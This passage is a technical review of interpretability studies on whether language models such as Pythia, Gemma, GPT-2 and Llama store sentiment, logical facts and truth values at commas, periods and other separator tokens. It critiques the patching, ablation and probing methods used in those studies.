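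Suppose the logit difference starts at 2.0. Swapping the words lowers it to 1.24, swapping the punctuation lowers it to 1.26, and swapping everything lowers it to 0.5. The counterpart story would give −2.0, so the full swap covers only 37.5% of the distance from 2.0 to −2.0. If the full swap includes the value vectors at every position, the rest of the difference between the stories must involve changes in attention, which the experiment holds fixed. In that case, punctuation accounts for about half of what passes through value vectors under fixed attention, but only about 18.5% of the full difference between the stories.

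### The same swaps in six other models

The published version repeats this experiment in six more open models, from the Pythia, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. Like Pythia-2.8b, all of them date from 2023 or 2024. The last column below is the effect of the punctuation divided by the effect of the full swap.

| Model | All values | Words before the comma | Commas and periods | Punctuation as share of all |
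|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% | 45% |
| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% | 65% |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% | 28% |
| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% | 43% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% | 40% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% | 25% |

Punctuation has a substantial effect in every model, which is good evidence that the result isn't specific to Pythia-2.8b. The size of the effect varies a lot. In Mistral-7b, punctuation matters six times as much as the words before the comma, while in Gemma-2b the words matter more. Both Gemma models clearly use punctuation here, although *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* found no reliance on it in Gemma on a task about logical facts. A model can evidently use commas and periods for one kind of information and not for another.

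In Pythia-2.8b, the separate effects add up to the full effect, but in the other six models their sum is smaller. The gap is between 21% and 28% of the full effect in five of them and 53% in Qwen-7b. Part of the gap may come from words such as "avoids", which come after the comma and so are not included in either of the smaller swaps. The two routes may also reinforce each other when both are swapped.

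Model size doesn't have a clear effect either. In the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families, the larger model has a higher ratio of punctuation effect to word effect. But in Pythia and Qwen, punctuation's share of the full effect is lower in the larger model.

### More text between the preference and the question

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether distance matters. They shortened the preference sentences to "John loves parties." and "Mark hates parties." and put irrelevant text after each, for example about a red hat that John wears while cycling. They then swapped the value vectors either at the periods that end the preference sentences or at the words before them. Dividing the effect of the periods by that of the words gave these ratios in Pythia-2.8b:

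| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of periods ÷ effect of words |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The words matter more than three times as much as the periods when there is no irrelevant text, but with 22 tokens of it, the periods matter 15% more than the words. This would be expected if the model uses nearby words directly and relies on summaries for text further away.

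The ratio could rise because the periods' effect grows or because the words' effect shrinks, and Tigges and colleagues don't report the two separately. If only the words' effect shrinks, the model becomes less sensitive to the words but doesn't read more from the periods. The model may also store the preference on other tokens as the text gets longer. For example, the "He" that starts the sentence about the hat refers to John and could store his preference, but neither swap includes that token.

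The stories in the main experiment also had no irrelevant text, but the ratio of punctuation to words was 37/38, or 0.97, which is higher than in the first row. Those stories had "and avoids them whenever possible" after each comma, and probably two punctuation marks to swap in each sentence instead of one. Either difference could explain the higher ratio, so the finding that punctuation and words matter equally depends on how the sentences are built.

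Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts, but call their result only a first step. The longest insertion was 22 tokens, about the length of a sentence, and the trend might level off soon after that.

### Commas in real film reviews

Template stories are convenient for patching because every text has a counterpart of the same length. To test natural text, Tigges and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews with sentiment labels from human readers. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and counted the model's answer as "positive" or "negative" depending on which word Pythia-2.8b gave a higher probability. They kept only reviews that contain at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%.

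Real reviews have no matching counterparts, so the researchers used ablation instead of patching. To remove the sentiment direction from a vector, they replaced its component along that direction with the average over the dataset. In a separate test, they replaced the whole vector at each comma with the average comma vector, layer by layer.

| What they removed | Where | Change in logit difference | Accuracy |
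|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction | All tokens | −71% | 62% |
| Random directions | All tokens | Less than 1% | Above 99% |
| Sentiment direction | Commas only | −18% | 82% |
| Everything specific to that comma | Commas only | −17% | 81% |

The preprint's abstract presents these results as shares of above-chance accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, so the model has 50 points to lose. Removing the direction everywhere costs 38 of them and removing it at commas costs 18:

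$$\frac{38}{50} = 76\% \qquad\qquad \frac{18}{50} = 36\% \qquad\qquad \frac{18}{38} \approx 47\%$$

The last figure is the basis for the claim that "nearly half" of the direction's effect passes through commas. Measured by logit difference, the share is 18/71, or about 25%. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference as a measure, so by their standard a quarter is the better summary.

The two measures disagree because the effect is uneven. Removing the direction at commas changed 18% of the answers from right to wrong. If it had lowered every review's logit difference by 18%, none of the differences would have changed sign, and every answer would have stayed right. The commas must matter a great deal in some reviews and little in others, or else many reviews had small logit differences to begin with.

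Whatever the right share is, the direction works at commas even though Tigges and colleagues fitted it on adjectives in template reviews and did not select reviews in which a comma follows a sentiment phrase. A comma in a real review therefore seems to hold sentiment in much the same form as a word like "perfect". In the last row of the table, averaging the whole comma vector does hardly more damage than removing that one direction, so most of what the model uses from a comma in this task appears to be sentiment.

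### Would another neutral word do as well?

Testing only on reviews the model already classified correctly makes some loss of accuracy likely after any disturbance. Suppose a model classifies 700 of 1,000 reviews reliably and the other 300 at chance. It gets about 150 of those 300 right, so the filter keeps 850 reviews. An ablation that only re-randomized the chance answers would turn about 75 of the 150 correct ones wrong. Accuracy would fall from 100% to 91%, even though the model could still classify the 700 reviews reliably.

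The random directions are a weak control for this, although removing them changed almost nothing. Vectors in Pythia-2.8b have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction usually captures very little of their variation, and removing it disturbs a vector much less than removing the sentiment direction or averaging the whole vector. A fairer comparison would be a direction that captures as much variation as the sentiment direction but is unrelated to sentiment.

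Tigges and colleagues do not report a more important control, which is ablating other neutral words in the reviews, such as "the" or "and". Every token after a sentiment word can carry some of its sentiment, so ablating any common word in the same part of the sentence might do as much damage as ablating commas. If ablating an equal number of "and"s also caused an 18-point drop, that would show that sentiment spreads through the text, but not that the model preferentially stores it at commas. *Punctuation and Predicates* also lacks this control and leaves other tokens to future work.

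The template experiments partly fill this gap. In GPT-2 small, patching across positions singled out the second "movie". In Pythia-2.8b, path patching singled out the commas for two of the most important heads. However, the comma in those stories is also the first token after the phrase. Testing a version without commas, such as "John hates parties and avoids them", would show whether "and" serves the same role. If it did, the comma's position would matter more than the fact that it is a comma.

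### When later layers compensate

An ablation can also underestimate a comma's normal role, because later parts of the network may compensate for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation for attention heads in Pythia-1B and other models in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, then compared the drop in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit drops by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the network has made up 0.3.

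They found such compensation in many later heads, across models of different sizes. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the network overcompensated, making the right answer more likely after the ablation than before.

Part of the cause, possibly 30%, is the step that rescales the residual stream. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. With $S$ and $S'$ for the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta DE$ for the change in the head's direct contribution, Rushing and Nanda derive

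$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

If a logit is 15, a head contributed 0.5 to it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the result is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Compensation through the final rescaling should matter little for the film reviews, because the rescaling multiplies the scores for "positive" and "negative" by the same factor and so can't change which is larger. Other kinds of compensation can still correct a wrong answer. For example, later heads may draw more on the words themselves when the sentiment at a comma is removed, and the 18-point drop would then understate how much the model normally relies on commas.

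Ablation could also overstate a comma's importance. Rushing and Nanda distinguish self-repair from downstream breakage, in which later components perform worse after an ablation than the lost information alone would explain. Replacing a comma's whole vector with an average could cause such breakage, because the average mixes commas from different places in different sentences. The story experiments avoid some of these problems because they freeze the attention weights, so heads cannot shift their attention to other tokens, and they take replacement vectors from real commas in matching positions.

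Even so, the model would not normally combine new values with old attention weights. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) lists activation patching among the methods that deliberately create such unusual states.

### When a fitted direction creates the effect

The results that use the sentiment direction have another weakness. DAS chooses a direction because patching along it changes the output, but the patch can do this by activating a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. A version of that network for the soup example shows what can go wrong.

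Suppose a vector has three numbers. The first is −1 for a negative text and 1 for a positive one, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, although changing it would affect later layers. The third has the same values as the first, and later layers do use it. If the output is twice the second number plus the third, the negative text's vector (−1, 0, −1) gives −1, and the positive text's vector (1, 0, 1) gives 1.

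Patching the negative text along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, using the DAS formula above, changes the vector to (0, 1, −1) and the output to 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for the positive text. The output changes only because the patch makes the second number nonzero, and that number plays no part in normal processing, so the network only appears to keep the verdict along this direction. Ablation can mislead in the same way. Setting the component along this direction to its average, zero, gives (−0.5, 0.5, −1) and an output of 0, so the verdict seems to vanish.

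Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this danger and include simpler methods as a check. On treebank phrases in Pythia-1.4b, the DAS direction reversed 53.5% of the answers, while a direction from a linear probe reversed only 16.8%. DAS may find the right direction more accurately because it uses information about the output that a probe doesn't. But the gap would also appear if the DAS effect partly depended on inactive parts of the network.

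Wu and colleagues have disputed how common this problem is in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). One warning sign is that patching a direction has more effect than patching the whole vector that contains it. In one experiment in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a misleading direction in an MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole MLP scored −8% on the same scale. But a direction that the same researchers considered valid also had more effect than the whole vector, so this sign alone doesn't show that a direction is misleading.

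Removing the sentiment direction at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly as much as the 19-point drop from replacing the whole comma vector with its average. Neither the whole-vector ablation nor the swaps in the party stories use a fitted direction, so DAS can't have created their effects. The evidence that Pythia-2.8b uses its commas is therefore stronger than the evidence that this one direction describes the information stored there.

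*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* proposes testing a direction more directly by removing the part that later layers can't read and patching along the rest. In the three-number example, this leaves only the second number, which is zero in both texts, so the patch does nothing and the illusion disappears. Tigges and colleagues don't report this test for the sentiment direction. Running it on the comma vectors would show whether the model normally reads sentiment along that direction.

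## Logical facts at periods in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma

A single number is enough to record that John dislikes parties. A period that helps with a logic puzzle has to hold more:

> Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?

The answer is "True", but neither statement contains it. A model has to keep track of who is tall and then apply the rule to that person.

*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses this puzzle to illustrate RuleTaker, a 2020 dataset of facts, rules and questions. The rules don't have to be true of the real world, so a model can't rely on real-world knowledge to answer. In an example from Clark and Tafjord, two of the dataset's creators, a model should conclude that iron nails conduct electricity if the rules make iron a metal, and that they don't if the rules make iron an insulator. The paper uses a version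 in which the possible answers are True, False and Unknown.

The first result on separators came in 2024 from Chauhan and Geiger, in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on RuleTaker and found that the model gathers crucial information about facts and rules at the periods. Chauhan and other colleagues added two larger models in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, a 2025 preprint published in March 2026. The main results are the same in both versions.

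### Zeroing one layer at a time

None of the three models could do the task well before fine-tuning, and worked examples in the prompt made little difference:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy before fine-tuning | With examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 27% | 32% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 44% | 44% | 93% |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 45% | 44% | 96% |

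Guessing would get 33% if the three answers were equally common. Most of the ability to solve these puzzles therefore came from fine-tuning, and the results may not apply to the original models. Fine-tuning could also change GPT-2 more than the others, because Chauhan and colleagues adjusted all of its weights. For DeepSeek and Gemma they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices.

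The necessity test zeroed the residual stream after a single layer at every period and at the question mark. The sufficiency test zeroed it at all the other tokens. Both tests measured accuracy and were repeated layer by layer.

Zeroing a period in a given layer doesn't remove what other tokens have already copied from it, so the period counts as necessary in that layer only if later layers still depend on it.

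In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in the last five of its twelve layers (7 to 11). In DeepSeek, it was sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17 but not necessary in any of those.

For GPT-2, Chauhan and colleagues also tested the periods and the question mark separately:

| Tokens | Necessary in layers | Sufficient in layers |
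|---|---|---|
| Periods | 0 to 4 | 7 |
| Question mark | 4 and 7 to 11 | 4 and 7 to 11 |

The question mark alone accounts for all five layers in GPT-2's main result, so the evidence that periods store context has to come from the early layers, layer 7 and the swapping experiment below.

### The question mark as the last token

The question mark differs from the other separators because it seems to end the prompt, which consists of the facts and rules, the word "Question:" and then the question. Chauhan and colleagues don't specify which position the answer comes from, but decoders normally produce it from the vector at the last position. If that is the question mark, its importance after layer 11 follows from the design, because zeroing its vector there must destroy the answer and zeroing all the others can't affect it.

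The result in layers 7 to 10 is what one would expect of any last token, since the information for the answer has to get there eventually. It isn't automatic, though, because later layers could still refill the question mark from other tokens. In *Relation Before Entity* (2026), patching the final token of factual prompts changed the answer in about 2.4% of cases in early layers and in 88% to 97% in late ones. Patching the token that named the entity changed it in 90% to 100% of cases in early and middle layers and in 2% to 4% in late ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a similar shift in three models, on prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". The last token there is "the", which is an unlikely place for a dedicated summary.

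A simple control would be to add a few words after the question mark, such as "The answer is", and repeat the tests. If the question mark stayed necessary in late layers, that would be much better evidence that the model stores information there.

The DeepSeek result doesn't fit this account so easily, because punctuation was sufficient but not necessary in the last layer. If a model produces its answer from one position after the last layer, punctuation can be sufficient there only if that position is a punctuation mark, since otherwise the model would be answering from a vector of zeros. Zeroing the punctuation should then make the model give the same answer to every question. Perhaps one answer is so common that always giving it scores well, or the last layer in the plots isn't the last in the network. Chauhan and colleagues give DeepSeek 24 layers in one place and 22 in another.

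### Damage without lost information

A residual stream of zeros never occurs in normal processing. GPT-2 rescales the stream before each attention module with

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the numbers in $x$, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. For $x = 0$ the result is $\beta$, so in the next layer a zeroed period, a zeroed "Harry" and a zeroed "tall" all have the same key and value vectors. After that layer, each position contains only what the layer has just added, and the next rescaling enlarges this to a normal length. Later layers then work with vectors unlike any from training.

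In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy is high when only the question mark is kept, so the question mark must already hold enough information for the model to answer. But accuracy is low when Chauhan and colleagues zero only the periods, even though the question mark is intact. Losing the information at the periods can't fully explain the low accuracy, because the model can answer without it.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, zeroed the periods, and varied the share of remaining tokens they kept from one in fifteen to four in five. Accuracy fell as they kept more of these tokens.

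Attention sinks could produce the same pattern. If a head at the question mark uses a period as its sink, zeroing the period may lower the period's attention score, so the head copies an average of words it normally ignores. This average can interfere more with the answer when more of those words are left intact. The periods would then be necessary because they absorb attention, regardless of what they store about Harry. Chauhan and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it may not account for layers 0 to 3, where the question mark isn't sufficient by itself.

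It's also odd that the question mark is sufficient in layer 4 but not in layers 5 and 6, because the residual stream carries its contents forward. Later additions could obscure those contents, but the result may also depend on how the network reacts to so many zeros.

This problem affects the necessity results more than the sufficiency results. Unusual activations tend to lower accuracy, so low accuracy after zeroing the periods may be a side effect. High accuracy with nearly everything else zeroed is less likely to be accidental. In the published version, Chauhan and colleagues also raise the problem that other tokens may compensate for the zeroed ones, but the sufficiency test leaves few tokens that could do so. Periods passed the sufficiency test in layer 7, which is fairly good evidence that they hold useful facts there.

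### Taking a period from another prompt

The swapping experiment avoids zeros. Take these two prompts:

> Dave is nice. Fiona is grey. If someone is happy, they are cool.

> Ben is purple. Adam is cool. All happy are sad.

Chauhan and colleagues run the model on the Dave prompt, but at one layer they replace the residual stream at its first period with the one from the period after "Ben is purple". They then ask "Is Ben purple?" The Dave prompt never mentions Ben, so the right answer would normally be "Unknown". If the model answers "True", it presumably got the fact from the replaced period. The score is the share of cases where the model's answer fits the prompt that supplied the replacement.

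In GPT-2 the score peaks at layer 4. In DeepSeek it stays just above 20% in the first few layers, jumps to about 60% at layer 4 and then drops back to 20%. In Gemma the swap has a negligible effect.

Chauhan and colleagues also swapped the words of the first sentence but not its period. The score for this swap starts high in all three models and then drops sharply. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the drop coincides with the peak for the period, which is the study's best evidence for a relay. Before layer 4, the fact is still mostly on the words, so swapping the period has little effect. After layer 4, other tokens have probably copied the fact. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that in GPT-2 it moves on to the question mark around layer 7, where either the periods or the question mark alone are sufficient.

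The raw scores overstate the effect, because the model can give the expected answer even when the swap does nothing. DeepSeek's 20% before and after the peak is probably this baseline, which would leave about 40 points for the period itself. They also swapped the last word of a rule such as "All blue things are nice", and the score never fell below about 40% in any layer of any model. They conclude that the models keep returning to the word. But if the answer comes from the end of the prompt, swapping an earlier word after the last layer can't affect it, so a score of 40% there must be a baseline.

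The score drops clearly for conditional rules. Replacing "happy" in "If Dave is nice then he is happy" gives a score of around 50% in GPT-2's first layer and 5% by layer 6. By then the model no longer reads the word at its own position. It may have moved the information to the period or elsewhere.

Some questions in the swapping dataset test only whether the original fact has disappeared. For example, the answer to "Squirrel chase rabbit?" should change from "True" to "Unknown". A swap could cause that change by disrupting the model, without carrying over any new fact. Questions like the one about Ben are more convincing, and separate scores for them would help. Swapping in a period from an unrelated third prompt would be another useful control.

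To answer the question about Ben, the period also has to record that Ben is the one who is purple. Adding up the vectors for the words wouldn't do this, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test a way around this in which the network combines each word, or filler, with a vector for its role. For the sentence about Ben, their formula would give

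$$W\,(f_{\text{Ben}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}} + f_{\text{purple}} \otimes r_{\text{predicate}}) + b$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and $W$ and $b$ turn the result into a vector of the right size. Vectors of this form closely matched internal representations in seven language models, including Gemma 3 27B. Editing a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" could make a model behave as if the lawyer were clever. This shows that models can use stored information about who did what, although Chauhan's experiments don't reveal whether the periods in RuleTaker have this form.

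### Why Gemma might differ

Gemma's result looks surprising next to the sentiment stories, where swapping punctuation in Gemma-2b reduced the logit difference by 42%.

The different measures may explain much of the disagreement. A 42% reduction leaves the model's answer the same, and Chauhan and colleagues count only changed answers, so their measure could miss an effect of that size. They also swap one period at one layer, whereas Tigges and colleagues swap several separators together. If Gemma uses the information at a period partly before layer 8 and partly after it, a swap at layer 8 affects only the later use. Measuring logit differences on RuleTaker would show whether Gemma's periods have an effect too small to change its answers.

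The task may matter as well. A preference is a simple fact, while a RuleTaker question may depend on several names, properties and rules, which might be easier to look up at the original words than to compress into a period. Tigges and colleagues also didn't fine-tune their models on the stories, whereas GPT-2 had to learn RuleTaker almost from nothing, and fine-tuning could change all its weights. This may have produced a reliance on punctuation that the original model didn't have.

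Chauhan and colleagues propose that models with shorter context windows, the maximum amount of text they can process, need to compress more. They rank the windows from shortest to longest as GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma. But their table lists 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma, so by this argument Gemma should rely on punctuation more than DeepSeek. The sentiment results don't support the idea either, because swapping punctuation affected Mistral-7b more than Pythia-2.8b, which has a shorter window.

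Their other suggested explanations include distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and differences in how the models rescale the residual stream. They say GPT-2 rescales after each module, but it rescales before each one, as DeepSeek does. Distillation works as an explanation only if they used a second-generation Gemma, because Google introduced it with that generation. They name Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, but their plots stop at around layer 17, which would fit the first-generation Gemma 2B, with 18 layers. If they used that older model, it would also be the same base model as in the sentiment experiment, leaving only the task, the fine-tuning and the method to explain why the results differ.

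Chauhan and colleagues call their explanations speculative. The experiment compares only three models, which differ in size, training data and fine-tuning method, so it can't separate the effects of these factors.

### Later tests on newer models

The closest later test uses four newer or larger models without fine-tuning. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on short puzzles such as:

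> A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is

The symbol ¬ means "not", so C is true. Changing B to True makes C false. Chen and colleagues ran the model on the changed version, patched in the residual stream from the original at one token and layer, and measured how far the answer moved back.

In early layers, the tokens with the most influence were the truth values of the facts. In middle layers it was the last token of the expression, and in late layers the last token of the query, here "is". Chen and colleagues call these boundary tokens and conclude that information gathers on them.

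Two of the three were expected. The truth value is the word that differs between the two versions, so patching it early amounts to correcting the prompt. The query's last token comes just before the answer, so it has the same advantage as the question mark in RuleTaker. The middle layers are more informative because the end of the expression, a closing bracket in this example, is the same in both versions. It can therefore affect the answer only by carrying information from earlier tokens, as one would expect of a relay.

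The commas after the facts don't seem to play this role. They appear to fall under "others", where the average effect is close to zero. That average could still hide an effect at a comma. If patching one comma had an effect of 0.3 and patching nine other tokens in the category had none, the average would be 0.03. But the comma is less necessary for these models because the truth value ends its clause, as "cold" does in the soup example and "tall" does in "Harry is tall." Zeroing words like these in RuleTaker and comparing the result with zeroing the periods would test whether punctuation has a special role.

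When Chen and colleagues put the expression before the facts, causal masking kept information about the facts out of the expression's last token, so patching that token had no effect. Qwen3-8B still answered 74.2% of these prompts correctly, compared with 87.0% in the usual order, so the relay through the expression may help but isn't the only way to solve the task.

They also grouped attention heads by what they attend to and replaced the output of the most important ones with averages. "Splitting" heads attend to commas in early layers, "transmission" heads pass information along within a fact or expression, and "fact-retrieval" heads attend back to the truth values. For Qwen3-14B with the facts first, the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one changed as follows:

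| Heads replaced | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
| Random other heads | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

The heads that attend to commas matter more than random ones but less than the other two groups. Chen and colleagues think these heads mark the boundaries between clauses. The experiment doesn't show what the heads copy from the commas, so we can't tell whether it is a boundary tag or a stored fact. The comparison is less useful in the other two model families. Llama's accuracy was only 60.2% to begin with and stopped falling after eight heads, and Mistral got much worse even when the heads were random.

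All these results come from prompts that the model answered correctly in both versions. The Qwen models did so for about 75% of prompts when the facts came first, and Llama and Mistral for 35% to 38%. Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so some of Llama's and Mistral's correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

Other tests show no clear role for the end of a segment, or only suggest one. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether the last token of the query, which comes before the end of the prompt, was especially informative in Llama 3.2 1B. It didn't stand out, and probe accuracy rose steadily towards the prompt's final token. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) patched different categories of words in reordered reasoning problems and proposes that punctuation may help a model recover the sentence structure, which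 is different from storing facts.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patches every token of the prompt in turn, a control that Chauhan's study lacks. It tests a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Only two text tokens changed the model's answer when patched, the name of a shape and a later colon. The colon's effect peaked at 78.6% in layer 24, and from layer 30 the colon carried the answer itself, as one would expect if it is the last token. Patching any single token between the two did not change the answer, although the information had to pass from the shape to the colon. The researchers conclude that it was spread over several tokens. Gemma could also be storing its logical facts across several tokens, including the period, in which case swapping the period alone would have almost no effect.

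## Truth values, few-shot examples and rhyme plans at separators

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also patched every token of a prompt in turn, and in their case a period was among the few that mattered. They wanted to find where Llama 2 represents whether a statement is true. Their prompt starts with two statements about cities, each followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE", and ends with one for the model to judge:

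> The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:

Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the statement true. In Llama-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark patched the residual stream from the Toronto version into the Chicago version, one position and layer at a time. They measured log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), which equals the logit difference because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator.

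Patching had a clear effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last token and the period), and at the position where the model forms its answer. Directly decoding the vectors at the answer position gave words like "true" and "TRUE".

"Canada" and the period are identical in both versions, so they are relay points, like the closing bracket in the logic puzzles. Llama-2-70B shows the same behaviour, but Marks and Tegmark describe it as more dependent on context.

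The patch alone doesn't show what information the period stores. It could change the answer even if the period's vector held only "Toronto", because a later layer could compare that with "Canada". Marks and Tegmark proposed that the period stores the statement's truth value, and trained probes on its vector to test this.

### Why they trained the probes on the period

For Llama-2-13B, they took the residual stream after layer 15 at the period, since this was the last layer where that part of the statement had a strong effect. The statements came from several simple datasets about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. This time no worked examples preceded the statements, so nothing in the text prompted the model to judge whether they were true.

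Marks and Tegmark first plotted the vectors along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Vectors from the last word sometimes grouped by that word instead, with all the statements ending in "China" close together whether or not they were true. The period is the same token in every statement, so its vectors don't vary for this reason. This makes the period a good place to train a probe, but it doesn't mean the model mainly uses the truth value from that position.

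Their simplest probe uses the difference between the average vectors of true and false statements:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. They compared this with logistic regression, which fits the direction that classifies the examples best. If the vectors also vary along some other direction that isn't at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference. The result may classify well without being the direction in which the model represents truth.

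In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. A shared topic or sentence template can't explain that accuracy.

Probability is a more serious rival explanation, because true statements are often also likely text. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that answer makes the statement false. On negated Spanish translations, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was −0.89. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on such datasets, so the truth probes must detect something other than probability.

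### Shifting a statement from false to true

To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark added $\theta$ to the vectors at the end of a false Spanish translation, or subtracted it at the end of a true one. They scaled it to match the distance between an average false statement and an average true one, as the probe measures it. With $PD$ for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the score for false statements is

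$$\frac{PD^{-}_{\text{shifted}} - PD^{-}}{PD^{+} - PD^{-}}$$

The score is the fraction of the distance the model moves toward the opposite answer, as with the patched comma in the soup example. A score of 1 means the model treats the false statements as it normally treats true ones.

| Data used to fit the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
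|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Number comparisons, both directions | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction fitted on statements about cities can almost reverse the model's judgement of a Spanish translation, so the vectors at the end of a statement must affect the answer through something more general than the name of a city. The methods classified the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy but had quite different effects in the 13B model.

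In the last row of the table, the direction for likely text has a considerable effect, even though probes trained on that text are poor at recognising truth. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so this experiment can't fully separate their effects. Repeating it on the negated translations would separate them, because truth and probability diverge there.

The experiment also shifts the last token and the period together, so it doesn't show how much the period contributes by itself. It supports the view that the summarization motif extends beyond sentiment, with the summary stored at the end of the statement, including the period.

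### Templates and stopwords in few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt contains worked examples of a task, followed by a new case for the model to solve. The useful information is spread over the examples' texts and labels. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied which tokens the model reads when it reaches the new case.

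For news classification, each example has the form "Article:", a news text, a newline, "Answer:" and a label such as "Sports". Bai and colleagues sorted the tokens in these examples into three categories. Template tokens are the recurring parts, such as "Article:", "Answer:" and the newlines. Stopwords are punctuation marks and common words like conjunctions within the news text, and content tokens are the rest of that text. Among the separators, colons are therefore template tokens, commas and periods are stopwords, and newlines occur in both categories.

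The model first processed the whole prompt as usual. Bai and colleagues then stopped the new case from attending to some of the token categories, though it could always attend to the instruction and the labels. Because the blocking came after the prompt was processed, a template token may still hold information about the articles, as with late eviction from the KV cache.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six classification tasks, mostly with four examples in the prompt:

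| Model | No examples | Only content | Only stopwords | Only template | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 19.5 | 34.3 | 53.2 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.0 | 37.9 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.3 | 39.2 | 63.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 49.5 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| Llama 33B | 54.6 | 47.9 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 81.6 |

The models come within 3.4 points of their full accuracy when only the template tokens are available, but with only the content tokens, three of the five do worse than with no examples. Content tokens far outnumber the other kinds, so the template's advantage isn't due to having more tokens.

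To test whether the template and stopword tokens had taken in information from the content words, Bai and colleagues also deleted those words before the model read the prompt. Accuracy fell further than when they only blocked attention to the content words, from 80.1% to 70.4% in Llama 33B and from 72.8% to 54.9% in Llama 7B. The same tokens remain in both conditions, but they could take in information from the articles only when the content words were still in the prompt. Some of the gap may instead arise because a news text reduced to commas and conjunctions is very unusual input.

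### Losing the format or losing the information

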